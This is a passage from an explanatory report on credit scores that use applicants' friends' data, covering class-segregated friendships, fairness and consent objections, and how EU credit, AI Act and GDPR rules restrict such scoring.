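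Heller and colleagues avoided this by predicting only who would get shot. Illinois hospitals must report gunshot wounds, so the police learn of nearly all of them, whichever neighbourhoods they patrol most. The predictions for black Chicagoans were right on average, although the researchers warn that uneven policing could still make the model rank individuals in the wrong order. The model made no predictions for a third of the people who were shot, because they had had too little contact with the police.

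## Who has well-off friends, and what a friends' score does to people without them

Most of the ties a lender could use come from schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods, not from arrests as in Chicago. Rich and poor Americans are often in different ones, so a score that counts friends' records will favour some people over others whose own records are just as good.

### Friendships between rich and poor

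The largest study of class and friendship in the United States, *Social capital I* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022), covers 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44 and 21 billion friendships. It included people who had used Facebook in the past 30 days and had at least 100 friends in the country. More than 80 per cent of Americans that age use Facebook, and the researchers treat friendships there as a stand-in for friendships in general.

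The researchers could not see what individuals earned, so they combined 22 facts about each person, such as education and average neighbourhood income, into an index of economic and social standing. They then ranked everyone against people of the same age. The rankings agreed closely with public income figures for postal areas, high schools and colleges.

People in the poorer half of this ranking have 38.8 per cent of their friends in the better-off half, compared with 70.6 per cent for people in the better-off half. Better-off people have 25.4 per cent more friends, so if class made no difference to who befriends whom, 55.6 per cent of everybody's friends would come from the better-off half. The poorer half's share is about 30 per cent lower than that. The gap is widest at the extremes, where 2.5 per cent of the poorest tenth's friends belong to the richest tenth.

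Most people's Facebook friends include many acquaintances, so the researchers repeated the analysis with each person's ten closest friends, judged by how often they interacted publicly on the site. The sorting by class was slightly stronger among these friends, so a lender that looked only at a few close friends would not avoid the problem.

Chetty and colleagues also measured friendships across age groups and languages, but they published no comparable figure for race, and their evidence on it is indirect. Poor children are less likely to move up the income scale in racially segregated areas, and differences in how often poorer people have better-off friends can explain this pattern. In the Federal Reserve's sample of credit records, white people were twice as likely as black people to be authorised users on somebody else's card, but many of those ties were marriages, so this is weak evidence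 about friendship.

### Whom people meet and whom they befriend

A poorer person may have few better-off friends because she meets few better-off people, or because those she meets don't become friends. In *Social capital II*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) separated these causes using friendships they could assign to one of six settings: high schools, colleges, religious groups, recreational groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods. They calculated how an average poorer person's friendships would change if her circumstances were changed, step by step, to match those of an average better-off person.

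| Step | Friends from the better-off half | Share of the gap this step closes |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 42% | |
| She makes friends in the same kinds of setting, such as college | 46% | 12% |
| Her school, church, workplace and so on also have as many better-off members | 60% | 42% |
| She also befriends the better-off people in them at the same rate | 77% | 46% |

Just over half of the gap therefore comes from where people make friends and who else is there. The researchers call the rest "friending bias", a statistical term for any difference between the people in a group and the friends someone makes there. It does not imply that anyone is prejudiced. A school that puts richer and poorer pupils in separate classes would produce friending bias even if every pupil were happy to befriend the others.

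Friending bias also varies by setting. In their own neighbourhoods, poorer people befriend better-off people 17 per cent less often than the mix of residents would suggest, but in religious groups they do so 3 per cent more often than the mix of members would suggest. Preferences cannot be the whole explanation, because the same people mix much less outside their religious groups.

### Two applicants with the same record

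Suppose Grace and Holly both have credit records at the population average, and each has five friends. The records of Grace's friends average half a unit (50 points on the scale used earlier) above the mean, and those of Holly's friends average half a unit below it. In the model of Wei and colleagues at c = 1, the records of five friends get 71 per cent of the weight, so Grace's estimate is 0.36 units above the mean and Holly's is 0.36 units below it.

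In the paper, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns an estimate m into a chance of repayment. Grace's chance is about 59 per cent and Holly's is about 41 per cent. On their own records alone, both would have a 50 per cent chance.

No lender would want customers who repay only half the time, but the gap also matters for people with good records. As the earlier interest-rate example showed, the same difference in friends can double what they pay. Accurate records narrow the gap. At c = 10, two applicants with average records would have chances of repaying of 54 and 46 per cent.

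Poorer people are more likely to be in Holly's position. If everyone had five friends, each drawn independently at the average rates that Chetty and colleagues found, 84 per cent of the better-off half would have mostly better-off friends, compared with 30 per cent of the poorer half. These figures are rough because real friends come in clusters and economic standing isn't the same as a credit record, though the two are related. Wei and colleagues cite a report that most Americans with incomes under $60,000 have poor credit scores.

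Holly's 41 per cent could be accurate. In the model, people meet at random and then choose friends like themselves, so having friends with poor records is evidence about her. But the Facebook data suggest that much of the sorting happens before anybody chooses their friends. If Grace and Holly are equally likely to repay, and their friends differ only because Grace grew up in a richer suburb, the score overrates Grace by 9 percentage points and underrates Holly by 9. A lender that fitted its model to real repayments would probably give friends less weight, but any weight would still produce errors in the same direction for people like Grace and Holly.

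### Answering for other people's conduct

Even if the estimate is accurate, many people would object that Holly has done nothing to deserve it. To get the same estimate as Grace, her record would have to be 250 points better than Grace's at c = 1, or 45 points better at c = 10.

Every credit score rates people by what others did, as defenders of friends' scores can point out. A score based on Holly's own record groups her with earlier borrowers who had similar records, most of them strangers. She can leave that group by paying her bills, but she can't make her friends pay theirs. If one of their records contains a mistake, she has no right to see the record or correct it.

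Schneier (2016), in *The Risks—and Benefits—of Letting Algorithms Judge Us*, compares modern scores with the judgement of a local bank manager who knew his customers. That older system allowed discrimination and favours between friends. Credit scores like FICO's let people borrow from lenders who didn't know them or their families, so adding friends to the score would undo part of that gain. Schneier wants companies to publish their algorithms, accept outside oversight and let people challenge their results before a human. Those remedies would help if Holly's file mixed her up with someone else, but if the information about her friends is correct, she would have nothing to appeal.

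People seem to resent this kind of judgement even when little is at stake. Wei and colleagues mention that in January 2015 users of the Chinese app WeChat protested because it had not shown them a BMW advertisement. Some believed that the company had chosen its audience partly by whom people knew.

A prediction's accuracy doesn't settle whether lenders should be free to use it. The legal scholars Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz (2016) argue in *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked* that friendships should be protected much as medical information is. Knowing that someone has a terminal illness would help to predict whether they repay, yet American law mostly keeps lenders from using such information.

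### Friends as a stand-in for class and race

The previous objection would apply even if friendships had nothing to do with class or race. Because they do, a score can also treat poorer people or black people worse without the lender recording class or race. Wei and colleagues warn that this could happen wherever a legally protected trait is linked to creditworthiness and people tend to befriend others who share it. The lender may not intend this or even know it has happened.

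Class can also count against Holly twice. If she earns little, her own record probably shows it through higher debts or an occasional late payment. Her friends earn little too, so their records show it again. A statistical model can correct for some of this overlap, but only if the lender tests for it.

The technology scholar danah boyd (2023) offers a reason why such treatment is hard to fight. She observes that many twentieth-century equality movements worked by exposing long discrimination against people in socially constructed categories, and that much of the power of machine-learning systems lies in the networks they make. A lender that scores friends creates a new group, such as people whose friends pay late. Its members don't know they belong to it, so they are unlikely to compare their treatment or complain together.

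The evidence for this objection is stronger on class than on race. The Facebook study shows directly that poorer people have fewer better-off friends. Measuring how much a friends' score would disadvantage black applicants would require friends' credit records and the race of both applicants and their friends, and none of the lending studies covered so far has both kinds of data.

### The price of having poorer friends

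A friends' score also gives better-off people a reason to avoid poorer ones. Suppose Grace loses touch with one of her five friends and makes a new one whose record is 200 points lower. At c = 1 her estimate falls by 0.29, which raises the interest rate on her loan by a third. This incentive drives the fragmentation that Wei and colleagues predict.

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz describe how people might change their online ties to protect their scores. People might unfriend anyone who has gone bankrupt or lost a job, and a well-paid executive might avoid following a charity for poor families. Someone might even hesitate to "like" the page of a best friend's debt-refinancing business. Social networks also keep alive friendships between former classmates or neighbours whose fortunes have since diverged. These friendships often cross class lines, and they would be among the most damaging to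 the better-off friend's score.

Losing better-off friends could do lasting damage to poorer people. Chetty and colleagues found that the share of poorer people's friends who are better off is one of the strongest known predictors of whether poor children move up in income. They estimate that children from poorer families would earn 20 per cent more as adults if they grew up in counties where such friendships were as common as they are for the average child of better-off parents. Living near richer people seems to help mainly when people get to know them. These results come from comparing places, so they don't prove that one more friendship raises one person's income by a given amount.

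Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz don't show that a credit score would end many friendships. They rely on similar behaviour elsewhere, such as students who delete or edit their social media accounts before applying to college. People can hide a friend online without ending the friendship, but they argue that friendships are harder to keep up without an online link, especially over long distances.

They also expect the pressure to be uneven, because wealthy people can keep whatever friends they like and pay a little more for credit, while people who need a cheap loan have more reason to remove friends from their lists.

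### Friends who never agreed

An applicant who gives a lender access to her social media accounts gets something in return, perhaps a better rate, but her friends get nothing and usually don't know she has done it. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz call the harm to them "derivative", because it comes from someone else's decision. The two assume that lenders keep what they learn and could use it if the friend later applies for a loan. Lenddo, for instance, held data on far more people than had ever applied for credit through it.

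Asking people to guard their own data does not solve this. Marwick and boyd (2014), in *Networked privacy*, studied how teenagers manage social media and concluded that privacy cannot be purely an individual matter, since other people can share information about you. A woman who never posts anything can still appear in her friends' photos, messages and contact lists. Such data can also be used outside lending. Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd (2014), in *Future of Labor*, raised the problem of employers paying outside firms to assess job applicants partly by their networks.

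Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz base much of their argument on what people expect. Someone who tells her friends about a divorce wants to keep them informed and doesn't expect a bank to use the news. They concede that this argument would weaken if lenders commonly used such information, because people would then expect it. The practice would then become more acceptable simply by spreading, which is an awkward result. A stronger objection is that an applicant can consent only for herself, however well known the practice becomes.

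Some friends do agree to be checked, such as guarantors, who promise to pay if the borrower doesn't and know what the lender will learn. Most lenders already accept guarantors, and few people regard that as spying on the borrower's friends.

### Unfairness without friends' data

The strongest reply to these objections is that the existing system is unfair too. People inherit many of the advantages that raise a credit score. A parent can add a child to an old credit card, lend money to prevent a late payment, or pay for college so that the child starts with less debt. Removing friends from the score would leave these advantages in place.

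In *Prediction and Fairness* (2014), the blogger Jeff Kaufman argues that most improvements in prediction make things worse for people who are already disadvantaged, because misfortunes cluster. People with low incomes are less likely to repay large loans, and people in poor neighbourhoods are more likely to have their cars vandalised, so accurate lenders and insurers charge them more. He still thinks that limiting what companies may know does more harm than good overall, and would rather allow the predictions and tax the rich to help the poor. He adds that this argument often leads to the predictions without the redistribution, which would not be an improvement.

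The reply works against anyone who thinks ordinary scores are fair. But it gives a lender no reason to add another source of inherited advantage to those scores unless the new data does some good that the old data can't.

That benefit would have to go to people with thin credit files. Those who can't borrow from banks often end up with very expensive payday loans. Refusing them all treats a reliable person like an unreliable one, which also fails to judge people as individuals. Lenders without data may also fall back on cruder guesses. Kaufman cites research on employers who had guessed which applicants used drugs partly from their race, and who hired more black applicants when they began testing for drugs.

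But friends' data would not help everyone with a thin file. If Grace and Holly had no credit history at all, the model at c = 1 would rely entirely on their friends and give Grace a 62 per cent chance of repaying and Holly 38 per cent. Grace might then get her first loan, but Holly would be worse off than when the lender knew nothing about either of them. People with thin files include many recent immigrants and people with low incomes, and according to the Facebook figures, the poorer among them are the least likely to have friends like Grace's.

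### Using friends' data only to approve

An obvious compromise is to let friends' records help an applicant but never hurt her. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues proposed this for phone data. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz go further with what they call a limited "right to be unnetworked". Lenders could not generally use information about a person's social ties, but there would be five exceptions:

- the friend has agreed to guarantee the loan
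- a law requires the lender to use the information
- the lender runs a special programme, with written rules, for people who lack credit scores
- the lender needs the information to prevent or detect fraud
- the applicant asks the lender to consider it, and the lender treats her no worse for having asked

The last exception allows approve-only use for anybody. The paper says this would not harm people who decline, because lenders would draw no conclusions from their refusal.

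Whether that is right depends on how the lender hands out loans. Suppose 100 people with identical records apply, 50 from the poorer half of the population and 50 from the better-off half. The lender favours anyone with at least three better-off friends out of five. At the rates worked out above, about 15 of the poorer applicants and 42 of the better-off ones qualify.

Suppose the lender has money for only 50 loans. If it draws lots, the richer and poorer halves of the applicants can each expect 25. If it favours the 57 people with well-off friends, they get all 50 loans, and about 13 go to the poorer half. The poorer applicants lose nearly half their expected loans, even though the lender has not lowered anyone's score.

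The result is different if the lender can lend to everyone who meets a fixed standard. Suppose that none of the 100 would have met it on their own records. The 57 now do, so 15 poorer and 42 better-off people gain loans, and nobody loses one. The gap between the two halves still grows, from zero to 27 loans. Someone who cares mainly about how the poorest people do could accept this, but someone who objects to the gap itself could not.

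It is harder to protect people without well-off friends from higher prices, even if a lender uses friends' data only to give discounts. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000. Half the borrowers have well-off friends and a 4 per cent risk of default, and the others have an 8 per cent risk. Without friends' data, the lender breaks even by charging everybody 6.4 per cent. It then cuts the rate for the safer half to 4.2 per cent and promises not to raise anyone else's. At 6.4 per cent, it now loses about $21 on each loan to the other half. To break even, it must charge them 8.7 per cent, the same rate it would have set if it had openly penalised them for their friends.

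A lender with a high profit margin could absorb the loss for a while. But a rival could win over the safer borrowers by offering them the discount, leaving the first lender with the riskier half. Kaufman describes the same mechanism in reverse, where a law that stops lenders from charging riskier people more raises everyone else's rates. A rule against raising rates for people without well-off friends would prevent the increase, but it would give lenders a reason to refuse them loans.

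This problem remains even if every lender obeys the fifth exception. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz warn earlier in the same article that when some people gain by revealing good news, others come under pressure to reveal theirs, and those who stay silent look worse than they are. A lender forbidden to hold silence against an applicant can't mark her down individually, but its losses on ordinary loans still rise once the safest borrowers have moved to cheaper ones, and it will set its ordinary rate by those losses.

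Using the score only to approve applicants also doesn't resolve two of the other objections. The lender still reads the records of friends who never agreed to it, and if it rewards a high average, an applicant can still raise her score by dropping a poorer friend. If the lender instead counted only the good records among her friends, a poorer friend wouldn't lower her score. But people with more friends would then have more chances to qualify, and better-off people have about a quarter more friends.

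The safest version is the special programme for people without scores, provided the lender funds it with extra money and leaves its ordinary loans and prices unchanged. It would help people who would otherwise be refused, and few safe borrowers would leave the ordinary pool to join it. The lender could deal with consent by asking applicants to name friends willing to vouch for them. It would need the friends' help only briefly, since the study of Latin American borrowers found that a person's own repayments made family records nearly useless within a year. Holly would still be last in line for that first loan. To reach her, a lender would have to look at something other than her friends, such as whether she pays her rent on time.

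## European law: social network data barred from credit decisions

Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit rules have barred lenders from using social network data about an applicant's friends to judge whether the applicant can repay, even if the data would help the applicant or the applicant agrees to its use. The rules are in the Consumer Credit Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also bear on scoring people by their friends, are regulations and apply directly.

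### What the directive forbids

Article 18 requires a lender to assess whether a consumer can repay before it signs a loan, and allows it to lend only if the result indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. Article 18(3) limits the evidence to accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, in proportion to the size and risks of the loan. The lender can get this information from its own records, the applicant or outside sources such as credit databases, but "social networks shall not be considered as an external source". The same paragraph bars the use of the GDPR's "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

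If a credit database contains information taken from social networks, Article 19(5) bars lenders and credit brokers from processing that information.

The rules cover most unsecured consumer loans up to €100,000, including very small loans and "buy now, pay later" credit from third parties. They do not cover mortgages or loans to businesses, although data on contacts improved forecasts most for business loans. The directive defines a "creditor" as someone who lends in the course of a trade or profession, so private individuals on a site like Prosper could still judge each other by their online friends, as long as the site only matched them and did not lend.

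The reasons for the ban are in the recitals, the numbered explanations that open an EU law. In the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (2023), settled in September 2023, lawmakers relied mainly on data minimisation, the GDPR principle that an organisation should process no more personal data than it needs. They grouped social network data with health data, such as a history of cancer, as information that lenders should not use in a credit check. Recital 57 adds only that lenders should not process such data because nobody should use it to assess creditworthiness, which restates the rule.

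The recitals do not mention gaming, friends who never agreed to the use of their data, or people whose friends are poorer. The closest they come is a general commitment to data protection, non-discrimination and family life. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on consumer credits* (2021) describes the Commission's concerns about lenders using "alternative sources of data" and about how little borrowers could learn about assessments made by machine learning. It also reports that business representatives had asked the Commission to leave lenders enough flexibility in how they assessed applicants.

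### Which countries have put it into law

Member states had to pass their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later, according to Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*. Most missed the first date. Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists the 23 of the 27 states that received a first warning from the Commission. On 1 October 2026 the Commission sent a second warning to 16 states that had still not reported a complete set of laws and gave them two months to comply, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026).

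| Position on 1 October 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Not on either list | Denmark, Hungary, Italy, Slovakia |
| Warned at first, off the list by October | Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Greece, Lithuania, Sweden |
| Still on the list | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain |

A country on the October list may still have a new law. Vixio counts France as having finished transposing the directive in September 2025, and Poslovni dnevnik's *Od 20. studenog na snazi će biti novi zakon o potrošačkom kreditiranju* reported that a new Croatian act would take effect on 20 November. The Commission may have found gaps in these laws or may not have received the full paperwork. Spain had not approved its reform when the deadline passed, as Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported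 the next day. Austria got off the list through a Consumer Credit Act 2026, which the country's retail trade association, Handelsverband, described in its release *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026).

The delay matters to borrowers because a directive alone cannot impose duties on a private company. A Spanish applicant whose bank checks her Facebook friends cannot sue it for breaking Article 18(3). She can ask a court to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and she can rely on the GDPR. The previous directive, from 2008, still governs agreements signed before 20 November 2026 (Bandini, 2023, *European Union*, US Library of Congress).

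Member states may not loosen the rule for their own borrowers with little credit history. The directive harmonises the areas it covers, so states can weaken or tighten its provisions only where it permits.

### Facebook friends

The lending rule in Facebook's patent would be illegal under the directive because the lender uses a social network as an external source when it requests the applicant's list of friends from it.

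The applicant might instead download her list of friends and upload it to the lender's website. Article 18(3) names the consumer as a permitted source, so a literal reading would allow this. Recital 55 suggests the opposite, because it excludes information "obtained from social networks" no matter who obtained it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that its articles lack. A court would probably still follow the recital, since any lender could otherwise avoid the ban by adding an upload button to its application form.

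The lender would also face the objection that Article 18(3) allows only information about the consumer's own finances, while her friends' credit scores describe their finances. This wording may do more to stop network-based scores than the sentence about social networks, because it applies regardless of where the data came from.

The ban concerns assessments of creditworthiness, so it doesn't settle whether a lender may look at a Facebook profile to check that an applicant is who she claims to be, as one of Lenddo's products did. A lender doing that would have to satisfy the GDPR.

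### Call records

The directive does not define "social network". Sociologists use the term for any web of ties, including the call network in the study by Óskarsdóttir and colleagues. Lawmakers almost certainly meant the everyday sense, a platform such as Facebook or Instagram. In that sense, a phone company is not a social network, so the explicit ban does not cover its billing records.

It is less clear whether messaging apps count as social networks. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, classes Facebook and Instagram as online social networking services but WhatsApp and Messenger as communication services. That classification doesn't bind a court interpreting the credit directive, but a lender that wanted to analyse WhatsApp contacts would cite it.

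Call records may not meet the requirement that evidence concern the applicant's finances. An unpaid phone bill is a debt and plainly qualifies, but whom the applicant calls at night does not look like a financial circumstance, however well it predicts default. If "economic circumstances" covered anything that affects repayment, as a lender could argue, the list of permitted evidence would exclude almost nothing.

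Contacts can also reveal the special categories of data that the directive forbids. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that data can fall into those categories even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly, as the name of a spouse can reveal sexual orientation. Regular calls to a mosque, a trade union or a cancer clinic could do the same, so a lender that fed a whole call network into a model might process forbidden data without intending to. EU privacy rules for telecoms also generally require the phone company to delete or anonymise call data once it no longer needs them for the connection or the bill, unless the customer consents to certain other uses.

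### Bank transfers between friends

Suppose Ana's brother sends her €300 a month, and she applies for a loan at the bank where they both have accounts. The bank may count the €300 as income, because the transfer is part of her finances and appears in the bank's own records. It may also count the money she regularly sends to a friend as an expense.

The bank goes further if it lowers Ana's score because her brother is behind on his credit card. His arrears are not her financial circumstances, but if she depends on his €300, his trouble affects her ability to repay, and a careful loan officer might well ask about it. The text does not settle whether the bank may use his record for that reason. The argument for using it is much weaker if they only split restaurant bills, and it does not justify a graph neural network that averages the data of everybody she has paid.

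A payment app that also lets people follow each other and comment on transfers might count as a social network, and the explicit ban would then apply to its data. The directive gives no test for such mixed services.

### A score bought from a third party

In the fourth case, a scoring company collects data on an applicant's friends from a social network, computes a score, and sells the lender only the score. Lenddo began selling a similar service in 2015.

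Article 19(5) bars the lender from processing "personal data processed from social networks" held in a credit database. The phrase could include a score computed from such data, since the score is itself personal data. It could also mean only the underlying records, which the lender in this case never sees. The wider reading fits the purpose better, because the narrow one would let a lender buy from a supplier a score that it may not compute itself.

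Other parts of the directive make it difficult for the lender to claim ignorance. The lender must keep a record of the information it used and explain the logic of an automated assessment to an applicant who asks. It cannot do either without knowing roughly what went into the score.

Articles 18 and 19 bind only lenders and credit brokers, so a company that just computes and sells scores has no duty under these articles to avoid social network data. Its duties come from data protection law and the AI Act.

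### Social scoring under the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, prohibits a short list of AI uses, including social scoring. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses on its page *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

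Several conditions must hold before the ban on social scoring applies. An AI system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time. It must do so on the basis of their social behaviour or their personal characteristics, including characteristics it has merely inferred. And the score must lead to bad treatment of one of two kinds:

- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one where the data arose
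- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour

Either kind is enough. The Commission's original proposal covered only public authorities, but the final Act applies to companies too.

The plain average of five friends' scores might not meet the AI Act's first condition, that the software be an AI system. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and the Commission's guidance on what counts as an AI system leaves out very simple statistical predictions, such as forecasting with an average. The Act may therefore not cover this score, even though it covers a graph neural network that does the same job more accurately. The Consumer Credit Directive has no such gap, because it bars the data however the lender uses them.

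For scores that count as AI, the source of the friends' data matters. If a lender marks Holly down because of what her friends post or "like", it is using social behaviour to judge credit, which is close to the first kind of bad treatment. If it marks her down because her friends missed loan payments, it is using lending data for lending, so the ban would apply only if the treatment was of the second kind. Holly has done nothing, so it is hard to see how any penalty could be in proportion to her behaviour, but the lender would reply that the score is justified because it is accurate.

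The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, distinguish banned scoring from ordinary credit scoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines let lenders score borrowers on relevant financial data if the treatment is justified and proportionate and the score does not rely on "unrelated social context data". The law firm Wiggin reports the guidelines' example of a banned system, which judges creditworthiness from variables with no apparent connection to that purpose.

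The phrase "no apparent connection" is open to dispute. Friends' late payments predict a person's own, though often weakly, and a lender could call that a connection. But if correlation were enough, almost no data would be barred, because lenders only use variables that correlate with default. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

The Commission takes a similar view of data that stand in for class or race. In the section of its guidelines on exploiting vulnerable people, it says that a system with an accidental bias against poorer people does not automatically exploit them. A company has a weaker defence if it knows its system unlawfully discriminates, can foresee significant harm and fails to correct it. This section covers systems that distort people's behaviour, so it would seldom apply to a credit score. But it suggests that a lender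 who had measured how a friends' score affected poorer applicants could not claim the bias was accidental.

### Sesame Credit and what people get wrong about it

Discussions of social scoring usually turn to China, and often to Sesame Credit. Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched it in January 2015 inside the payment app Alipay. It scored users from 350 to 950 and listed five factors: credit history, ability to meet commitments, personal details, behaviour and preferences, and personal connections. Chinese press reports put the weight of connections at about 5 per cent, which would let a user's friends move the score only a little.

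Sesame Credit was an optional service from a private company, and people used it mainly to avoid paying deposits on things like hotel rooms and rented bicycles. Many Western articles wrongly described it as the Chinese government's rating of every citizen. The government's "social credit system", which the State Council outlined in 2014, is a separate and much looser collection of blacklists and compliance records, many of them about companies. Some towns have given residents points, but there is no national score for individuals.

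China's Supreme People's Court shared its list of people who had not obeyed court judgments, usually by failing to pay, with Sesame Credit, which lowered their scores. No published evidence supports the claim that a friend's political posts could lower a user's score. However, Sesame Credit's owner, Ant, never published the formula, so outsiders could not check exactly how it used connections. The claim that playing video games lowered the score has a better basis, because in 2015 a Sesame Credit manager told a Chinese magazine that someone who played for ten hours a day would be considered idle.

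In 2015 China's central bank invited eight companies, including Sesame Credit, to prepare for licences to run personal credit bureaus. In 2017 a senior official of the bank said that none of them met its requirements, and in 2018 the bank instead licensed a single new company in which all eight held small stakes.

A European copy of Sesame Credit would combine data on shopping, bill payments and friendships and use the result for hotels and bicycles, which looks like treatment in an unrelated context. But the AI Act bans this only if the treatment is detrimental, and a customer with a low score paid the same deposit that everybody used to pay. Any approve-only score therefore raises the question of whether withholding a favour counts as harm. The one-year loans in the previous section suggest that it sometimes should, because the discount for people with well-off friends raised the rate for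 everybody else.

### The high-risk rules for credit scoring

A credit score that avoids the ban still counts as "high-risk" under the Act if it uses AI to judge individuals' creditworthiness. Systems that only detect financial fraud are exempt. Companies that build high-risk systems must check their data for errors and bias, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. A lender must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and rejected applicants can ask what part the system played in the decision.

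The Act originally had these duties start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. They did not postpone the ban on social scoring, so for now it applies to AI credit scores without the testing and documentation that would help a regulator enforce it.

### Friends who never applied for a loan

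The GDPR protects anybody whose data an organisation processes, including people who aren't its customers. Suppose Ana gives a lender access to her contacts, and the lender stores the name, number and repayment record of her friend Ben. Ben has the right to ask the lender what data it holds about him and where it came from, to have mistakes corrected, to object to the processing and, in many cases, to have the data erased.

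The lender also needs a legal basis for processing Ben's data, and Ana's consent does not provide one. The lender would probably claim a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against Ben's interests, including what he could reasonably expect. If Ben has never dealt with the lender, he would not expect it to keep a file on him. If he once borrowed there, the lender collected his record to manage his loan, and using it to judge Ana is a new purpose that the lender would have to justify separately.

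The lender must tell Ben within a month that it has his data and name the source, which would reveal that Ana had been asking for a loan. A lender might escape this duty by showing that informing thousands of contacts would take disproportionate effort, but a regulator weighing the interests involved would then count the scale of the collection against it. Either way, a lender would find it hard to run a friends' score while respecting both people's privacy.

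The GDPR's predecessor already gave people these rights when Lenddo was building its profiles, and it applied to companies established in Europe or using equipment there. Since 2018 the GDPR has also covered companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU. But Ben must know about the file before he can ask for it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score and got only the score and a general outline of the method. SCHUFA treated the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank made the decision, while it only supplied a number.

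Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that producing a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that borrowers could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the bank would have to give one but lack the information, while the agency that had the information would have no duty to share it.

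The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover companies that sell scores based on applicants' friends, but the ruling gives applicants a claim against them. To sell such a score in Europe, a company would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, such as the applicant's explicit consent or a national law with proper safeguards. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below 500 plainly relies on it strongly enough, but one that combines the score with thirty other variables in its own model may not, even though the score could still decide many borderline cases.

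The directive gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever an assessment involves automated processing, so an applicant doesn't have to prove that the computer decided alone. She can get an explanation, give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision, though the lender may still refuse the loan.

After the ruling, the German government proposed a law to bar scoring agencies from using data about people's use of social networks, their addresses, or payments into and out of their bank accounts. The law would have answered the question about bought scores, and much of the question about transfers, far more clearly than the directive does. The bill lapsed when the parliament's term ended early in 2025.

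### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her finances inadequate. She asked the agency how it had reached that result, but it cited trade secrets and refused to answer fully. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was good.

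On 27 February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The Court suggested that an agency might explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. If the agency believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Member states cannot exclude whole classes of information from disclosure in advance.

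This kind of explanation is awkward when a score is based on an applicant's friends, because it can disclose a friend's score. The applicant in the first section has five friends, who score 560, 590, 610, 640 and 700. The most useful explanation for her is that she would have passed if the friend with 560 had scored 710.

Even an average can reveal a friend's credit score. Suppose the lender tells an applicant only that her five friends average 620 and that she needs 650. She disconnects from one of them, applies again, and learns that the other four average 635. The five scores total 3,100 and the remaining four total 2,540, so the friend she dropped has a score of 560. If the lender scored her on her own record, it could explain the score fully without telling her anything about anyone else. With a score based on her friends, it must either withhold part of the explanation or expose their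 information, and a regulator would have to settle the balance case by case.

### The case against a flat ban

The best argument against the ban concerns thin-file borrowers, who have little credit history. The directive forbids a lender to lend unless its assessment shows that the applicant will probably repay. A lender that lacks evidence must refuse, so barring any source of evidence can lead to more refusals. Contacts' records are one such source, and in the phone-call study they helped most when the lender had no bank data.

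The ban also rules out more careful designs, such as the special programmes that Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz proposed for people without credit scores. A lender could not use social network data in these programmes even if the applicant and all her friends consented. No member state may make an exception, so nobody in the EU can lawfully run a trial of such a programme.

The rule also fits poorly with the harms described in the previous section. Because it bars data by source, it excludes some information about the applicant's own conduct, such as a work history on LinkedIn. But the directive does not expressly forbid using the applicant's address, which can indicate class at least as well as her friends can.

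These objections are weaker in Europe than in the places where Lenddo lent. EU law has given legal residents a right to a basic bank account since 2016, and a few months of statements show income, rent and regular bills. Article 18(11) of the directive also helps people with short records by forbidding lenders to base their assessments exclusively on credit history. Relatives' records lose most of their value once a person has a short credit history of their own.

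Contacts can still help an applicant if they take on some of the risk. Two people can apply together, and the lender then assesses their joint ability to repay. Recital 55 also lets the lender consider guarantees, such as a brother's promise to pay, although the lender can't consider his presence on the applicant's list of friends.

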